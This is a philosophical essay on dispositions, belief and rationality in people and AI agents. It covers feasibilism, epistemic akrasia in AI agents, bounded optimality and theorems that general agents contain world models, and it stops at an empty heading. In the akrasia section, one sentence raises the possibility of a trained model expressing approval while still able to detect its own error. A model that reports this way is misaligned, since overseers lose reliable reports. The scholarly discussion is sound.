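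After this correction, most of the apparent convergence in overall structure disappeared, but agreement about neighbours remained. To measure such agreement, one finds the k items nearest to each item in each network and counts how many are the same. With n items in all, two unrelated networks would on average share a fraction

k ÷ (n − 1)

of their neighbours, or 1 percent for 10 neighbours among 1,001 items. Real networks shared significantly more than chance predicts, even when one represented images and the other text. But they didn't agree on how far away the neighbours were.

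This is awkward for Churchland, who says that two individuals have the same conceptual framework only if the distances in their spaces match. He could require only that the same things be near each other in both spaces, and his success condition would remain structural. But he would still have to choose a measure of distance, since Ann's nearest neighbour was Beth by one measure and Carol by the other. There is also no consensus on what the networks are converging to, as *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) reports. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) objects that earlier comparisons between neighbourhoods and whole spaces varied both the scale and the kind of structure at once.

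The networks that Guarini and colleagues trained don't contradict the finding about neighbours. They were tiny and learned from fewer than 90 photographs, and two networks can agree far more often than they would by chance while disagreeing about many faces.

Similarity between networks is also poor evidence that they know anything. *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) compares language models with 1.5 billion to 72 billion parameters. Untrained models with random weights were more alike than trained ones, scoring 0.864 against 0.612 on a common measure of similarity. Gröger and colleagues found that this measure rises with layer size, so the exact figures may mislead. But the untrained models have learned nothing, so shared knowledge can't explain their similarity, and their shared design is the more likely cause.

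Trained networks might also be alike because they share a mistake. Churchland himself observes that two maps can match perfectly even though the city they depict is imaginary. If every network learned from photographs in which only women had long hair, they might all classify long-haired men as women, and their agreement would be no reason to trust their classification of the next long-haired man.

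## A detective judged by her dispositions

People are sometimes warned about their own reasoning, whereas a face-recognition network gets no warning that hair length is a poor guide to a person's sex. Even an expert's warning can be mistaken. In *Dispositional Evaluations and Defeat*, Maria Lasonen-Aarnio imagines a woman called Lobelia, who works through real forensic cases while she waits in a hut in the Pyrenees for her friends to climb a mountain. She weighs the evidence in one case competently and comes to know that Penelope committed the crime.

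Then a friend who specialises in expedition medicine examines Lobelia and says that she has hypoxia, a lack of oxygen that impairs people's reasoning while it still seems fine to them. The friend is wrong, because people don't normally develop hypoxia at that altitude. Lobelia doesn't know that the friend is wrong, but she still believes that Penelope did it.

Philosophers call the friend's warning higher-order evidence, which is evidence about whether someone's reasoning was sound. Many think Lobelia's belief is no longer rational, but it is hard to say why. A reliable process produced the belief, and a remark about oxygen has no obvious bearing on what Penelope did. Lasonen-Aarnio answers that Lobelia shows a bad disposition by keeping the belief, however good her reasons for forming it were.

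### The best disposition available

Lasonen-Aarnio, who now publishes as Maria Lasonen, calls the general view feasibilism in *The Good, the Bad, and the Feasible* (2026). On this view, people should form and keep beliefs, and choose and act, through the best dispositions available to beings like them. To assess a person's belief, we identify the disposition behind it and consider other relevant cases in which the same disposition would operate. We assign a value to the result in each case and average the values, giving more weight to the more relevant cases. Then we compare this score with the scores of the other dispositions she could have shown in her situation. Her belief passes if its disposition scores best or close to best.

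Goldman asked whether a process produces truth often enough, whereas feasibilists ask whether the person could have done better, given what minds like hers can do. Nobody can be disposed to wear a seat belt only on journeys that end in a crash, so a sensible person wears one every time. Climbers check their knots before every climb for a similar reason. A climber who checked only after making a mistake would need to notice the mistake first, which would make the check unnecessary.

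Lobelia has the same difficulty. If she really had hypoxia, her reasoning would still seem fine to her, so she can't be disposed to ignore such warnings only when they are false. She can keep her belief or suspend judgment, and whichever she does, she would do the same in cases where the warning is true. The relevant cases fall into three groups, so the score for keeping the belief is

score = a × k + b × t − c × f

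Here *a* is the share of cases in which her reasoning was sound and she knows who did it, *b* is the share in which her reasoning was flawed but happened to reach the truth, and *c* is the share in which her belief is false. Knowledge scores *k*, a merely true belief scores *t*, a false belief scores −*f*, and suspending judgment scores zero. If *f* is greater than both *k* and *t*, as Lasonen-Aarnio assumes, suspending judgment is better than believing whenever *c* is at least half.

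She supposes that warnings like the doctor's are right in 90 percent of the relevant cases. Suppose also that 5 of every 90 flawed conclusions happen to be true, that knowledge and true belief are each worth 1, and that a false belief costs 2. The score for keeping the belief is then

0.10 × 1 + 0.05 × 1 − 0.85 × 2 = −1.55

If the friend had mentioned only a 10 percent chance of hypoxia, and nine-tenths of flawed conclusions were false, the score would be 0.90 + 0.01 − 0.18 = 0.73, and Lobelia should keep her belief. So the view doesn't require people to second-guess themselves whenever an error is possible.

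Lasonen-Aarnio thinks Lobelia can still know that Penelope did it, even though Lobelia is open to criticism for believing it. Lasonen-Aarnio accepts that many epistemologists would disagree, and suggests that they have mistaken a bad disposition for a lack of knowledge.

Feasibilism also differs from the biologists' practice of judging a choice by its results. Suppose a woman terrified of spiders reasons badly whenever she believes one is near. If she were disposed to believe that there were none nearby, whatever her evidence, she would form better beliefs about everything else. Feasibilism still counts this disposition as bad, because the beliefs about spiders that it produces are often false.

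Lasonen-Aarnio's *Perspectives and Good Dispositions* applies the same approach to choices. Floodwater is rising towards ten miners, who are all in one of two shafts, and you have no evidence about which. You have enough sandbags to block one shaft. Blocking the right shaft saves all ten miners, blocking the wrong one saves none, and blocking neither saves nine. Since blocking a shaft at random saves only five on average, you should block neither, even though it is certain that blocking one of the shafts would save all ten.

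Philosophers usually explain this by saying that you should act on the information you have. Lasonen-Aarnio says instead that you have no feasible way of choosing that responds to where the miners are. Her explanation suits someone who hopes to do without belief, because it also applies to an automatic flood barrier with no sensor in either shaft. For people, though, the two explanations are hard to separate because, as she accepts, what someone knows often explains which dispositions are feasible for them.

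### The deceived thinker

In one thought experiment, a demon misleads someone by giving her experiences exactly like yours. She reasons as carefully as you do, yet her beliefs about her surroundings are false. Most people feel that her beliefs are as justified as yours. Process reliabilism seems to imply that they aren't, because her ways of forming beliefs are completely unreliable where she is. Epistemologists call this the new evil demon problem. Siscoe, in *No Work for a Theory of Epistemic Dispositions*, credits the example to Stewart Cohen (1984).

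Lasonen-Aarnio's answer depends on which cases count as relevant. A case is relevant if it is normal, even when it is unlike the actual one and could not easily have happened. A glass wouldn't break in a room full of pillows, but it is still fragile because it would break in ordinary surroundings. Likewise, the deceived thinker is disposed to believe what she seems to see, and in ordinary surroundings this disposition gives people knowledge. So her beliefs can come from a good disposition even though they are false.

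This works well for someone the demon abducted yesterday. It is harder to apply to someone who has spent her whole life in the demon's world, because deception is normal there. Lasonen-Aarnio says that what is normal for a thinker often depends on the kind of world she is "anchored" to, but then something has to anchor the lifelong victim to our world. Her ancestry might do this, just as it determines the functions of her organs on Millikan's theory. But Swampman, who has no ancestors, would then have no normal conditions.

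### Two meanings of "rational"

Williamson (2017) argues in *Ambiguous Rationality* that philosophers shift between two standards for what it is rational to believe. On the content-oriented standard, it is rational to believe something if and only if one's evidence supports it. On the disposition-oriented standard, it is rational to believe something if and only if someone disposed to fit her beliefs to her evidence would believe it in the same circumstances with the same evidence.

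Williamson separates the disposition-oriented and content-oriented standards by imagining a device that secretly alters people's short-term memory while they calculate. It leads Innocent, an excellent mathematician, to conclude that 179 both is and isn't prime. Her belief meets the disposition-oriented standard because anyone with equally good dispositions would make the same mistake under the device's influence. But it fails the content-oriented standard because no evidence supports a contradiction. The device could also stop her from believing an obvious logical truth, even though her evidence supports it.

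The distinction suggests another way to think about the demon's victim. Williamson holds that a person's evidence is everything she knows, so the victim has much less evidence than you do. Her evidence may not support her belief that there is a tree outside, but someone with good dispositions would hold that belief in her place.

Mueller (2019), in *Two Questions, One Answer*, replies that Williamson's disposition-oriented standard doesn't capture the idea behind it, and replaces it with a "disposition-manifestation" standard. A belief meets this standard only if it would manifest the good disposition, so it isn't enough that someone with the disposition would hold it. Innocent's contradiction therefore isn't rational, because it results from interference with her disposition. Mueller thinks this change is enough to avoid the ambiguity.

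The replacement seems better for Innocent, and it is closer to feasibilism, on which the disposition a belief manifests also matters. But it doesn't settle the case of the demon's victim, because we still have to decide whether the demon interferes with her disposition or only gives her misleading experiences.

### Do dispositions add anything?

Siscoe doubts that appealing to dispositions improves on process reliabilism. He groups Lasonen-Aarnio's earlier papers with the work of Ernest Sosa and John Greco, and reads them all as saying that a belief is justified if and only if it comes from a disposition to believe the truth about the matter. He then considers four accounts of what a disposition is.

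| Account | A person is disposed to believe the truth if | Siscoe's objection |
|---|---|---|
| Simple conditional | She would believe it if she used the relevant faculty | No false belief could be justified |
| Normal conditions | She would believe it in normal conditions | Justified beliefs are sometimes false even in normal conditions |
| Suitable proportion | She would believe it in enough cases, with the nearest counting most | The nearest cases for the demon's victim are further deceptions |
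| Essentialist | Her faculty is by nature directed at the truth | Nothing independent shows which faculties are |

He illustrates the second objection with Julie, who reads in the *New York Times* that holding power poses changes people's hormone levels. Even if this is false, her belief is justified, because the newspaper is a reputable source and it is not abnormal for a good source to make a mistake.

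*Dispositional Evaluations and Defeat* answers the second and third objections. A disposition's score is an average, so if 95 of 100 reports in a newspaper are true, trusting it is a good disposition even on the day it misleads Julie. A case's relevance depends on how normal it is, not how near it is, so the demon's other deceptions need not count. The disposition might be one to believe what a reputable newspaper reports. It is not by definition a disposition to believe the truth, so whether it succeeds is a separate question.

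A more difficult objection uses Alvin Plantinga's example of a brain lesion that causes a patient to believe he has a brain lesion. A doctor runs tests and mistakenly tells him that he has none, but he can't stop believing it. The lesion never produces a false belief, yet the patient's belief seems unjustified. Lasonen-Aarnio could reply that the belief isn't properly his, as she says of beliefs that an outside force puts into someone's brain. She could also say that the success that matters is knowledge, which the lesion never provides. Siscoe objects that the demon's victim never has knowledge either, but her dispositions would give her knowledge in normal conditions and the lesion would not.

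These replies don't answer Siscoe's more general point. If we can call the demon's victim rational because her dispositions perform well in the actual world, a process reliabilist can do the same because her processes perform well there. Both theories get this verdict from their choice of relevant cases. Feasibilism still adds the comparison with what else the person could have done, and that comparison is what counts against Lobelia.

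### Losing one's reasons

In *Dispossessing Defeat*, González de Prado accepts that people in Lobelia's position should be cautious but gives a different explanation. Jane correctly calculates that she owes her friend Olga $55. She then learns that she has taken a pill that very probably makes her arithmetic unreliable, though it hasn't affected her. Her premises still entail that she owes $55, so learning about the pill doesn't weaken them as reasons.

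González de Prado argues that Jane no longer possesses those reasons. To possess a reason, a person must be able to rely on it competently, and a competent reasoner avoids situations in which she is likely to go wrong. A basketball player who shoots well but shoots whenever she gets the ball, even with a defender in front of her, lacks this competence. So does a coroner who keeps trusting her blood tests after learning that 95 percent of the lab's samples are contaminated, even if hers happen to be clean. Jane should suspend judgment because the reasons she still possesses don't support a belief about the debt.

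On González de Prado's account, Jane can respond properly to all the reasons she possesses without believing what she thinks they don't support. On Lasonen-Aarnio's, a person's evidence and her good dispositions can conflict, which some philosophers find hard to accept. But the two accounts are closer than they look. González de Prado defines competences as a special kind of reliable disposition, and Jane loses her reasons because relying on them would show an unreliable one. He says his account works smoothly only for limited doubts, since a person who doubted all her reasoning would possess no reasons. It is also less useful than Lasonen-Aarnio's for replacing belief, because it brings back the idea of having a reason.

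### Believing against one's own judgment

Suppose Lobelia accepts the doctor's warning and concludes that her belief about Penelope is unjustified, but keeps the belief. She is then epistemically akratic, which means she believes something while also believing that her evidence doesn't justify it.

Lasonen-Aarnio (2021), in *Coherence as Competence*, also uses dispositions to explain what is wrong with akrasia. She compares an akratic person to an airport security worker who does nothing when a realistic fake bomb appears on the screen. Nobody is in danger this time, but the worker would do nothing about a real bomb either. Likewise, someone who ignores her own judgment about what she ought to do will also ignore such judgments when they are correct. Lasonen-Aarnio assumes that people can't be disposed to respond only to correct judgments, because a false belief seems just like a true one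 to the person who holds it.

Agolli (2026), in *Can an AI Agent Be Epistemically Akratic?*, argues that this assumption can fail for artificial agents. For example, an agent inspects a software library and correctly infers that attackers could exploit one of its functions. A reliable evaluator finds no particular mistake but warns that investigations like this one are usually defective. The agent's self-assessment, the part that judges whether its conclusions are justified, accepts the warning, but the agent keeps its conclusion. A designer might want to add a veto rule that withdraws any conclusion the self-assessment rejects.

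Agolli thinks the best argument for a veto is the one that counts against Lobelia. If an agent can't tell true warnings from false ones, and most warnings are true, it does better by deferring to all of them. But an agent that can tell them apart well enough, even if imperfectly, can do better than that, and the process that keeps or drops its conclusions might use information that its self-assessment can't.

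Some studies from 2025 suggest that this could happen in language models. Hadas Orgad and colleagues trained a classifier to detect a model's errors from its internal states. On one set of questions, the classifier scored 0.85, while asking the model whether its answer was true scored 0.74. On this scale, 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Dharshan Kumaran and colleagues found that a model's confidence, measured by the probabilities it assigned to the words of its answer, predicted whether it would change the answer after contrary advice. But these studies measured whether answers were correct, not whether the reasoning behind them was sound. Agolli acknowledges that nobody has shown that any current system has the arrangement his argument requires.

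### A thousand warnings

In Agolli's worked example, 1,000 conclusions have each received a warning. The warnings are right about 900, which are ill-founded because the reasoning was defective. The other 100 are well-founded. Keeping a well-founded conclusion gains one point, keeping an ill-founded one loses one point, and giving up a conclusion scores zero.

The agent has an internal signal that is present for 95 percent of well-founded conclusions and 5 percent of ill-founded ones, and it keeps a conclusion only when the signal is present. It can't use the signal when it assesses its own conclusions. Instead, it uses a separate, fallible check of the reasoning and approves a conclusion only when the check is favourable.

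| What is present | Well-founded | Ill-founded | What the agent does | Self-assessment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Signal and favourable check | 38 | 1 | Keeps the conclusion | Approves |
| Signal only | 57 | 44 | Keeps the conclusion | Rejects |
| Favourable check only | 2 | 19 | Gives it up | Approves |
| Neither | 3 | 836 | Gives it up | Rejects |

The agent is akratic about the 101 conclusions in the second row. A veto would remove them all.

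| Policy | Well-founded conclusions kept | Ill-founded conclusions kept | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Give up every conclusion | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Keep every conclusion | 100 | 900 | −800 |
| Follow the signal | 95 | 45 | +50 |
| Follow the signal, with a veto | 38 | 1 | +37 |

The self-assessment is right about 920 of the 1,000 conclusions. But its veto changes the outcome only in the 101 cases where it rejects a conclusion the agent would otherwise keep, and it is wrong in 57 of them. So a good overall record doesn't show that a critic should have a veto.

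The rejections are still useful. Suppose the agent also reports the conclusions it keeps, and each report gains or loses a point in the same way. Before reporting a conclusion, the agent can run a conclusive check that deducts 0.2 points. Reporting the 101 disputed conclusions unchecked would score 57 − 44 = 13. Checking them first would score 57 − 0.2 × 101 = 36.8. The 39 approved conclusions aren't worth checking, because only one of them is ill-founded. The agent therefore does best by keeping the disputed conclusions and treating its disapproval as a reason to check them before reporting them.

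The result depends on counting both kinds of mistake equally, as Agolli recognises. If keeping an ill-founded conclusion cost *w* points, keeping the disputed ones would be worthwhile only if

57 > 44 × w

so *w* would have to be below about 1.3. Lasonen-Aarnio assumes that a false belief costs more than a true one gains. At the cost of 2 points used above for Lobelia, the veto would score 36 and following the signal without it would score only 5. A sharper signal could bear a higher cost, so the example still shows that akrasia can be the better policy. It doesn't show that designers should generally expect it to be.

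The example also doesn't refute feasibilism, the view that good dispositions depend on what a thinker's makeup allows. An agent with a useful signal has an option that Lobelia lacks, and if following the signal scores best, then according to feasibilism the agent should follow it. But the claim that ignoring one's own judgment is always indiscriminate is false for this agent, because among the conclusions that its self-assessment rejects, it keeps 95 percent of the well-founded ones and 5 percent of the ill-founded ones.

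Agolli contrasts this agent with one that audits accounts. The auditing agent concludes that a company paid an invoice twice because two entries share a number, although numbers in that ledger often repeat. It correctly judges the conclusion unjustified but keeps it anyway. Both agents keep something they judge unjustified, but the auditor should give up its conclusion, while the other agent needs a better-informed self-assessment. Training an agent to make its conclusions and self-assessments agree could improve or worsen either one. Agolli therefore proposes that a negative self-assessment should prompt scrutiny, and should force the agent to withdraw a conclusion only if there is evidence that doing so improves the conclusions it keeps.

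### Testing the argument

Agolli proposes four tests. The first would examine conclusions that have received a credible warning and that the self-assessment rejects, and look for a signal of sound reasoning among them. To tell a signal of soundness from a signal of truth, researchers would need some true conclusions from bad reasoning and some false ones from good reasoning. They would also have to vary the correctness, credibility and forcefulness of the warnings independently.

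In the second test, researchers would strengthen or weaken the signal inside the agent while keeping the warning the same. If Agolli is right about how such an agent works, this should change which conclusions the agent keeps but not how it assesses them. Changing the evaluator's record should change the assessments but not which conclusions the agent keeps, whenever the signal is strong.

The third test would compare a veto, training for agreement, and a self-assessment that can use the signal but keeps its own checks. Agolli predicts that the veto will make agents lose more of their well-founded conclusions after misleading warnings, and that sharing the signal will reduce conflict without this loss. The last test would check whether training had changed the self-assessment itself or only what the agent reports, since a model might learn to express approval while still being able to find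 the error when asked differently.

None of this requires the agent to have beliefs. Agolli points out that a language model might output that a function is exploitable in response to one prompt and that its own analysis is inadequate in response to another, and that this would not be akrasia. He would attribute a belief only if the agent used the conclusion as an unconditional premise in further reasoning and as a guide to action. But the case against an automatic veto is the same if the two states are only the outputs of two processes.

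### Accurate output in place of true belief

Feasibilism assesses dispositions, but in Lobelia's case it still measures their success by knowledge or true belief. Someone who wants to replace belief could try to measure success by accurate output instead. Suppose a program reads forensic files and either prints a name or leaves the screen blank. A correct name scores 1, a wrong name −2 and a blank screen 0. When a reliable monitor warns that the processor is overheating, we can compare printing a name anyway with leaving the screen blank, using the same arithmetic as for Lobelia. Lasonen-Aarnio's framework already covers successes that aren't beliefs, such as scoring a penalty.

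One drawback of the substitution, though, is that we have to supply the question the program is answering. The belief that Penelope committed the crime is true or false regardless of our purposes, but the printed word "Penelope" could name the culprit or the victim. As with the frog, the program's score depends on which reading we choose.

If we judge only dispositions, we also lose some of the difference between knowing something and merely being right. Suppose a lottery has a million tickets and one winner, and a machine prints "will lose" for every ticket. It is right about all but one ticket, so its disposition is excellent if we judge it by accuracy. But many philosophers think nobody can know from the odds alone that a ticket will lose, and if we judge by knowledge, a disposition to believe it on those grounds is bad. We can recover part of this difference without mentioning belief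 by requiring the output to vary with the facts, as a good thermometer's reading does. The lottery machine fails this requirement because it prints "will lose" for the winning ticket too.

Belief is harder to do without when we ask whether the program has withdrawn a conclusion. Lobelia's fault was that she kept her belief after the warning, but printing a name is an event that ends once the name is on the screen. The program could erase the name and still use Penelope's guilt as a premise when it selected the next house to search. To find out whether it had given up the conclusion, we would have to look for a lasting state that guides its further reasoning and actions, which is very close to what Agolli requires of a belief.

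## A reward-trained agent and its model of the world

Engineers can train a program to act well without writing any claim about the world into it. Imagine a cart in a warehouse with a sliding door that often jams. The cart can press the door's button or take a long ramp. Its program keeps a score for each action in each place, and after every attempt it moves that score a tenth of the way towards the reward:

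new score = old score + 0.1 × (reward − old score)

The cart usually takes the action with the highest score and occasionally tries another. If pressing the button opens the door three times in ten and each opening earns one point, the score for that action eventually hovers around 0.3.

Engineers call such a program model-free, because it stores no predictions about what will happen next. A model-based program learns what its actions lead to and uses this to plan. As Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) recall in *General agents contain world models*, the roboticist Rodney Brooks argued in 1991 for doing without models because the world is its own best model. If Brooks was right, even very capable agents could be rational without beliefs about how the world works.

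### Definitions that leave belief out

In 1995, Stuart Russell and Devika Subramanian proposed a standard called bounded optimality, which judges a whole program rather than its separate choices. Let V(*l*, M, E) be the expected utility of running program *l* on machine M in environment E. The program is bounded optimal if

V(*l*, M, E) ≥ V(*l′*, M, E) for every program *l′* that M can run

Suppose a machine photographs parcels and sorts them into chutes, and a late choice scores nothing. The machine can run only three programs.

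| Program | Time needed | Correct when it finishes | Score per 100 parcels with 1 second each | Score with half a second each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Checks the label's colour | 0.2 s | 90% | 90 | 90 |
| Reads the postcode | 0.8 s | 99% | 99 | 0 |
| Reads the whole address | 1.5 s | 100% | 0 | 0 |

Reading the postcode is bounded optimal on the slow belt, and checking the colour is on the fast one. A machine twice as fast could read the whole address in 0.75 seconds, and doing so would be best on the slow belt. Macmillan-Scott and Musolesi (2023), in *(Ir)rationality in AI*, contrast bounded optimality with calculative rationality, which requires only that an agent would eventually find the best choice. On the original machine, the program that reads the whole address is calculatively rational, though it always answers too late.

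Bounded optimality resembles Lasonen-Aarnio's feasibilism, since both compare a disposition with the others available. The definition of bounded optimality doesn't mention belief, but which programs satisfy it depends heavily on the environment E. If E consists of a single horse race, a program that bets on the winner without looking at anything is bounded optimal. We can exclude this program by including many races in E, but the definition doesn't specify how many.

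Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Agents*, define agency instead of rationality. Roughly, a system is an agent if it would adapt its policy, meaning its rule for choosing actions, if its actions influenced the world in a different way. In a simple case, let π(R) be the policy the system has when its actions affect the world according to rule R. The system is an agent if

π(R) ≠ π(R′) for some other rule R′

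This version of the definition leaves out the causal models that Kenton and colleagues use to formalize it, but it is enough to test whether a thermostat is an agent. If someone rewires the heater so that it cools the room, the thermostat will still switch it on when the room is cold, so the thermostat isn't an agent. The cart is an agent, because if a mechanic fixed the door, the score for pressing the button would rise and the cart would stop taking the ramp.

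If the engineers had frozen the scores before the repair, however, the cart would have kept going up the ramp. The thermostat's designer would have wired it differently for a heater that cools. So the frozen cart fails the test, while the thermostat and its designer, considered as one system, pass it. This is much like the generality problem, because we have to decide what belongs to the system and how long it has to adapt.

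A restatement of this definition can easily reintroduce belief. *Agentic AI Needs a Systems Theory* (2025) adopts the definition but describes systems that would adapt "if they were aware" of the change, and adds the requirement that they can represent how actions relate to outcomes. The cart passes the original test without awareness, because a change in its rewards is enough to make it adapt.

Caspar Oesterheld, Abram Demski and Vincent Conitzer published *A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality* in 2023. Standard decision theory assumes that an agent can do any calculation, so it should know the trillionth digit of π. Their theory drops this assumption. An agent faces an endless series of choices, and each time it picks an option and estimates its reward on a scale from 0 to 1. A hypothesis is a rule that recommends an option and promises a reward. The agent is rational, relative to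 a set of hypotheses, if it meets two conditions:

- In the long run, its average estimate is no higher than its average reward.
- If a hypothesis in the set keeps promising more than the agent's own estimate, the agent keeps testing it by following its advice, and the total of (reward − promise) over those tests falls without limit.

Suppose that in each round an agent can take 40 cents or a ticket that pays a dollar if some distant digit of π is odd. Each round uses a new digit, and the agent has no time to calculate it. The agent always takes the 40 cents and estimates its reward at $0.40. One hypothesis recommends the ticket and promises $0.48. About half the digits are odd, so after 100 tests the rewards minus the promises come to around 50 − 48 = +2 dollars. Since the tickets have paid as much as the hypothesis promised, a rational agent must raise its estimate, and to avoid overestimating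 it must then start taking tickets. Another hypothesis promises $0.90 from the same tickets. Its total is around 50 − 90 = −40 dollars, so the agent may disregard it, apart from an occasional further test.

This agent needs no beliefs about π, but its estimates can be too high, and they help determine which hypotheses it must take seriously. If it estimates a value of 50 cents for a ticket that pays a dollar when a particular digit of π is odd, that estimate is the same as a 50 percent credence that the digit is odd. The theory therefore retains something much closer to belief than bounded optimality does.

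### Credences read off from choices

Frank Ramsey, in 1926, and the statistician Leonard Savage, in 1954, showed how to work back from choices to credences. Their results are called representation theorems. If someone's preferences satisfy certain axioms of consistency, such as the transitivity that biologists test in birds, then there are credences P and utilities *u* such that she always prefers the option with the higher expected utility:

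expected utility = sum over possible situations *s* of P(*s*) × *u*(result in *s*)

Ramsey started by looking for a claim whose truth doesn't matter to the person in itself. Suppose she prefers prize A to prize B, but doesn't mind whether she gets A if the claim is true and B if it is false, or B if it is true and A if it is false. Then her credence in the claim is one half. Her choices between bets on that claim reveal her utilities, which then make it possible to work out her other credences from her choices. For example, if a cart's utility is its number of points, and it is indifferent between 30 points for certain and 100 points only if the door opens, then its credence P that the door will open satisfies P × 100 = 30, so P is 0.3.

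The theorem shows that we can describe the cart as if it had this credence. Someone who wants to reduce belief to dispositions may think that is all there is to having one. Lyle Zynda objected in 2000 that other descriptions fit the same choices equally well. In his example, we replace each credence P with a number *b* that runs from 1 to 10:

*b* = 9P + 1

The cart now gives the door's opening a value of 3.7 and its staying shut a value of 7.3. These add up to 11 rather than 10, the value for certainty, so they break the rule that the probabilities of a claim and its negation add up to certainty. But if the cart maximises the sum of (*b* − 1) × *u* instead of expected utility, the gamble is worth 2.7 × 100 = 270 and the certain points are worth 9 × 30 = 270, so the cart is still indifferent between them. All its other choices also stay the same.

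If credences are only dispositions to choose, this seems like switching from Celsius to Fahrenheit, because the dispositions haven't changed. But the theorem still doesn't prove that the cart's real degrees of belief obey the laws of probability, since they obey them in only one of the two descriptions.

A related problem is that the cart's choices can't show whether its credence that the door will open is 0.3 or 0.6 unless we assume that points are worth the same to it whether or not the door opens. Suppose its credence is 0.6, but each point is worth half as much to it when the door opens and 1.75 times as much when it stays shut. The gamble is then worth 0.6 × 50 = 30, and the certain points are worth 0.6 × 15 + 0.4 × 52.5 = 30. The two options would also be equal in value if its credence were 0.3 and points were worth the same in both situations.

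Richens and colleagues add that fitting credences to an agent's choices doesn't show that it has learned anything about the world, because we may be able to find credences and utilities that fit even an agent that acts completely at random.

### Success in changed circumstances

More recent theorems start from how well an agent does in the actual world, not from the consistency of its choices. A forerunner is the good regulator theorem of 1970, often summarised as saying that every good controller of a system must be a model of it. Richens and Everitt (2024), in *Robust agents learn causal world models*, point out that the theorem shows only that some best controller responds to each state of the system in a fixed way. That response could be the same for every state.

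Richens and Everitt consider an agent that makes one decision and keeps doing well after its surroundings change. An invented example shows how its decisions reveal what it has learned. Suppose that 30 percent of parcels are fragile and that an agent scores a point for correctly guessing whether the next one is. Someone now replaces a randomly chosen share *q* of all the parcels with fragile ones and tells the agent what *q* is. The probability that the next parcel is fragile becomes

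*q* + (1 − *q*) × 0.3

The best guess changes from "sturdy" to "fragile" when this probability passes one half, which happens when *q* is about 0.286. So if we didn't know the original 30 percent, we could work it out by varying *q* and seeing where the agent's guess changes.

With enough changes of this kind, one can also recover which variables affect which others. Richens and Everitt prove that, in almost all environments, the choices of an agent that always responds optimally determine the whole causal model behind its rewards. If the agent falls slightly short of optimal, the error in the recovered model grows in proportion to the shortfall. Their example is a doctor who moves to a ward where every patient has already had a certain treatment. To make good decisions there without retraining, she has to know how the treatment affects diseases and how the diseases cause symptoms.

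The theorem requires the agent to cope with a very large set of changes, including changes to every variable in its environment. It covers only decisions that don't affect the environment, such as diagnoses and other predictions, so it doesn't apply to the cart, which changes its surroundings when it opens a door.

### A probability recovered from choices of goal

Richens and colleagues extended this approach to agents that act on their surroundings. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) notes that people use "world model" for many things, including video generators and learned simulators. Richens and colleagues use the term for estimates of how likely each action in each state is to lead to each next state.

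The environment is assumed to have a finite number of states, and the agent can see which state it is in and can get from any state to any other. The probabilities of the next state depend only on the present state and action, and they never change. The agent takes a goal as an input and always responds to the same goal and history with the same action. Goals can have several steps, such as reaching the kitchen and then turning on the dishwasher, and can include alternatives. The number of steps is the goal's depth.

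For every goal up to depth *n*, the agent's chance of success must be at least (1 − δ) times the best possible chance. If *n* is more than 1, its policy then determines an estimate of each probability P with an error no greater than

√[2P(1 − P) ÷ ((*n* − 1)(1 − δ))]

For a door that opens with probability 0.3, the limits are as follows.

| Greatest goal depth | Failure rate δ | Largest possible error |
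|---|---|---|
| 21 | 0 | 0.14 |
| 101 | 0.1 | 0.07 |
| 10,001 | 0.1 | 0.007 |
| 10,001 | 0.9 | 0.02 |

So even an agent that does much worse than the best possible agent must have an accurate model if it meets this standard on long enough goals.

The proof recovers the probability from the agent's choice between two goals. Suppose a more versatile cart has to press the door's button ten times, and it chooses its goal by first sounding its horn or flashing its lamp. If it sounds the horn, it succeeds if the door opens at most *k* times, and if it flashes the lamp, it succeeds if the door opens more than *k* times.

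| *k* | Chance of at most *k* openings | Chance of more than *k* | Better first action |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3% | 97% | Lamp |
| 1 | 15% | 85% | Lamp |
| 2 | 38% | 62% | Lamp |
| 3 | 65% | 35% | Horn |
| 4 | 85% | 15% | Horn |

An ideal cart switches from the lamp to the horn when *k* reaches 3, which gives an estimate of 3 ÷ 10, or 0.3. A cart whose chance of success may be as low as half the best possible could switch at 2, 3 or 4, giving an estimate between 0.2 and 0.4. The estimate becomes more precise with more presses.

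Richens and colleagues tested agents in an artificial world with 20 states and 5 actions. For goals of depth 50, the average error of the recovered probabilities fell from 0.157 to 0.034 as the agents' experience increased from 500 steps to 10,000. The error fell even though every agent failed completely at some goals, which violates the theorem's assumptions. But these agents were model-based, so they already contained a learned model. The experiments are good evidence that the method can recover a model from an agent's choices, but they don't show that a model-free agent would acquire one.

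### Short horizons and unusual goals

The result doesn't hold for agents that care only about what happens immediately after their next action. Richens and colleagues prove that even a perfect agent of this kind need not reveal anything about the probabilities. If every button opened the door equally often, any button would be as good as another, whether the door opened 1 percent of the time or 99 percent. If one button worked better, the agent would need to know which one, but not how well any of them worked.

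The theorem also doesn't apply to the thermostat or the frog, because neither pursues a range of goals. It therefore doesn't imply that either must contain a model of the world.

The goals in the proof are also unusual. Warehouse managers want parcels delivered, and they don't ask whether a door will open at most three times in ten. Choosing between the horn and the lamp is a bet on how often the door opens, so good choices unsurprisingly reveal the probability. Ramsey also uses bets, but he measures what the chooser expects, whereas Richens and colleagues require the agent to win as often as the real probabilities allow. They also fix the goal in advance, so there is no doubt whether a choice reflects the cart's credence or the value of its points.

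*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the theorem to agents that choose partly at random, provided δ is less than one half. This limit is needed because an agent that tossed a coin between the horn and the lamp would always have at least half the best possible chance of success, yet its choices would reveal nothing. Cifuentes also shows that simpler goals are enough for agents that don't choose at random. These goals offer only two sequences of steps, such as the door opening every time in one series of presses or staying shut every time in another.

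The theorem holds even when the agent can't see which state it is in. Cifuentes explains that, after its first action, the agent can achieve the goals in the proof by moving at random. It needs to know only which goal is more likely to come true, and it may achieve a goal without finding out that it has. If the goals concerned only what the agent could observe, and every state looked the same, the agent could perform perfectly without knowing any of the probabilities. A penalty for taking too long might also make the theorem false.

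Goyal and Yadav, in *Goal-Optimal Agents Necessarily Learn Predictive World Models in POMDPs with episodic resets*, treat limited observation differently. They assume one can reset the agent's world and test the agent repeatedly, and they recover a model of what the agent will observe.

### Belief, summary or neither

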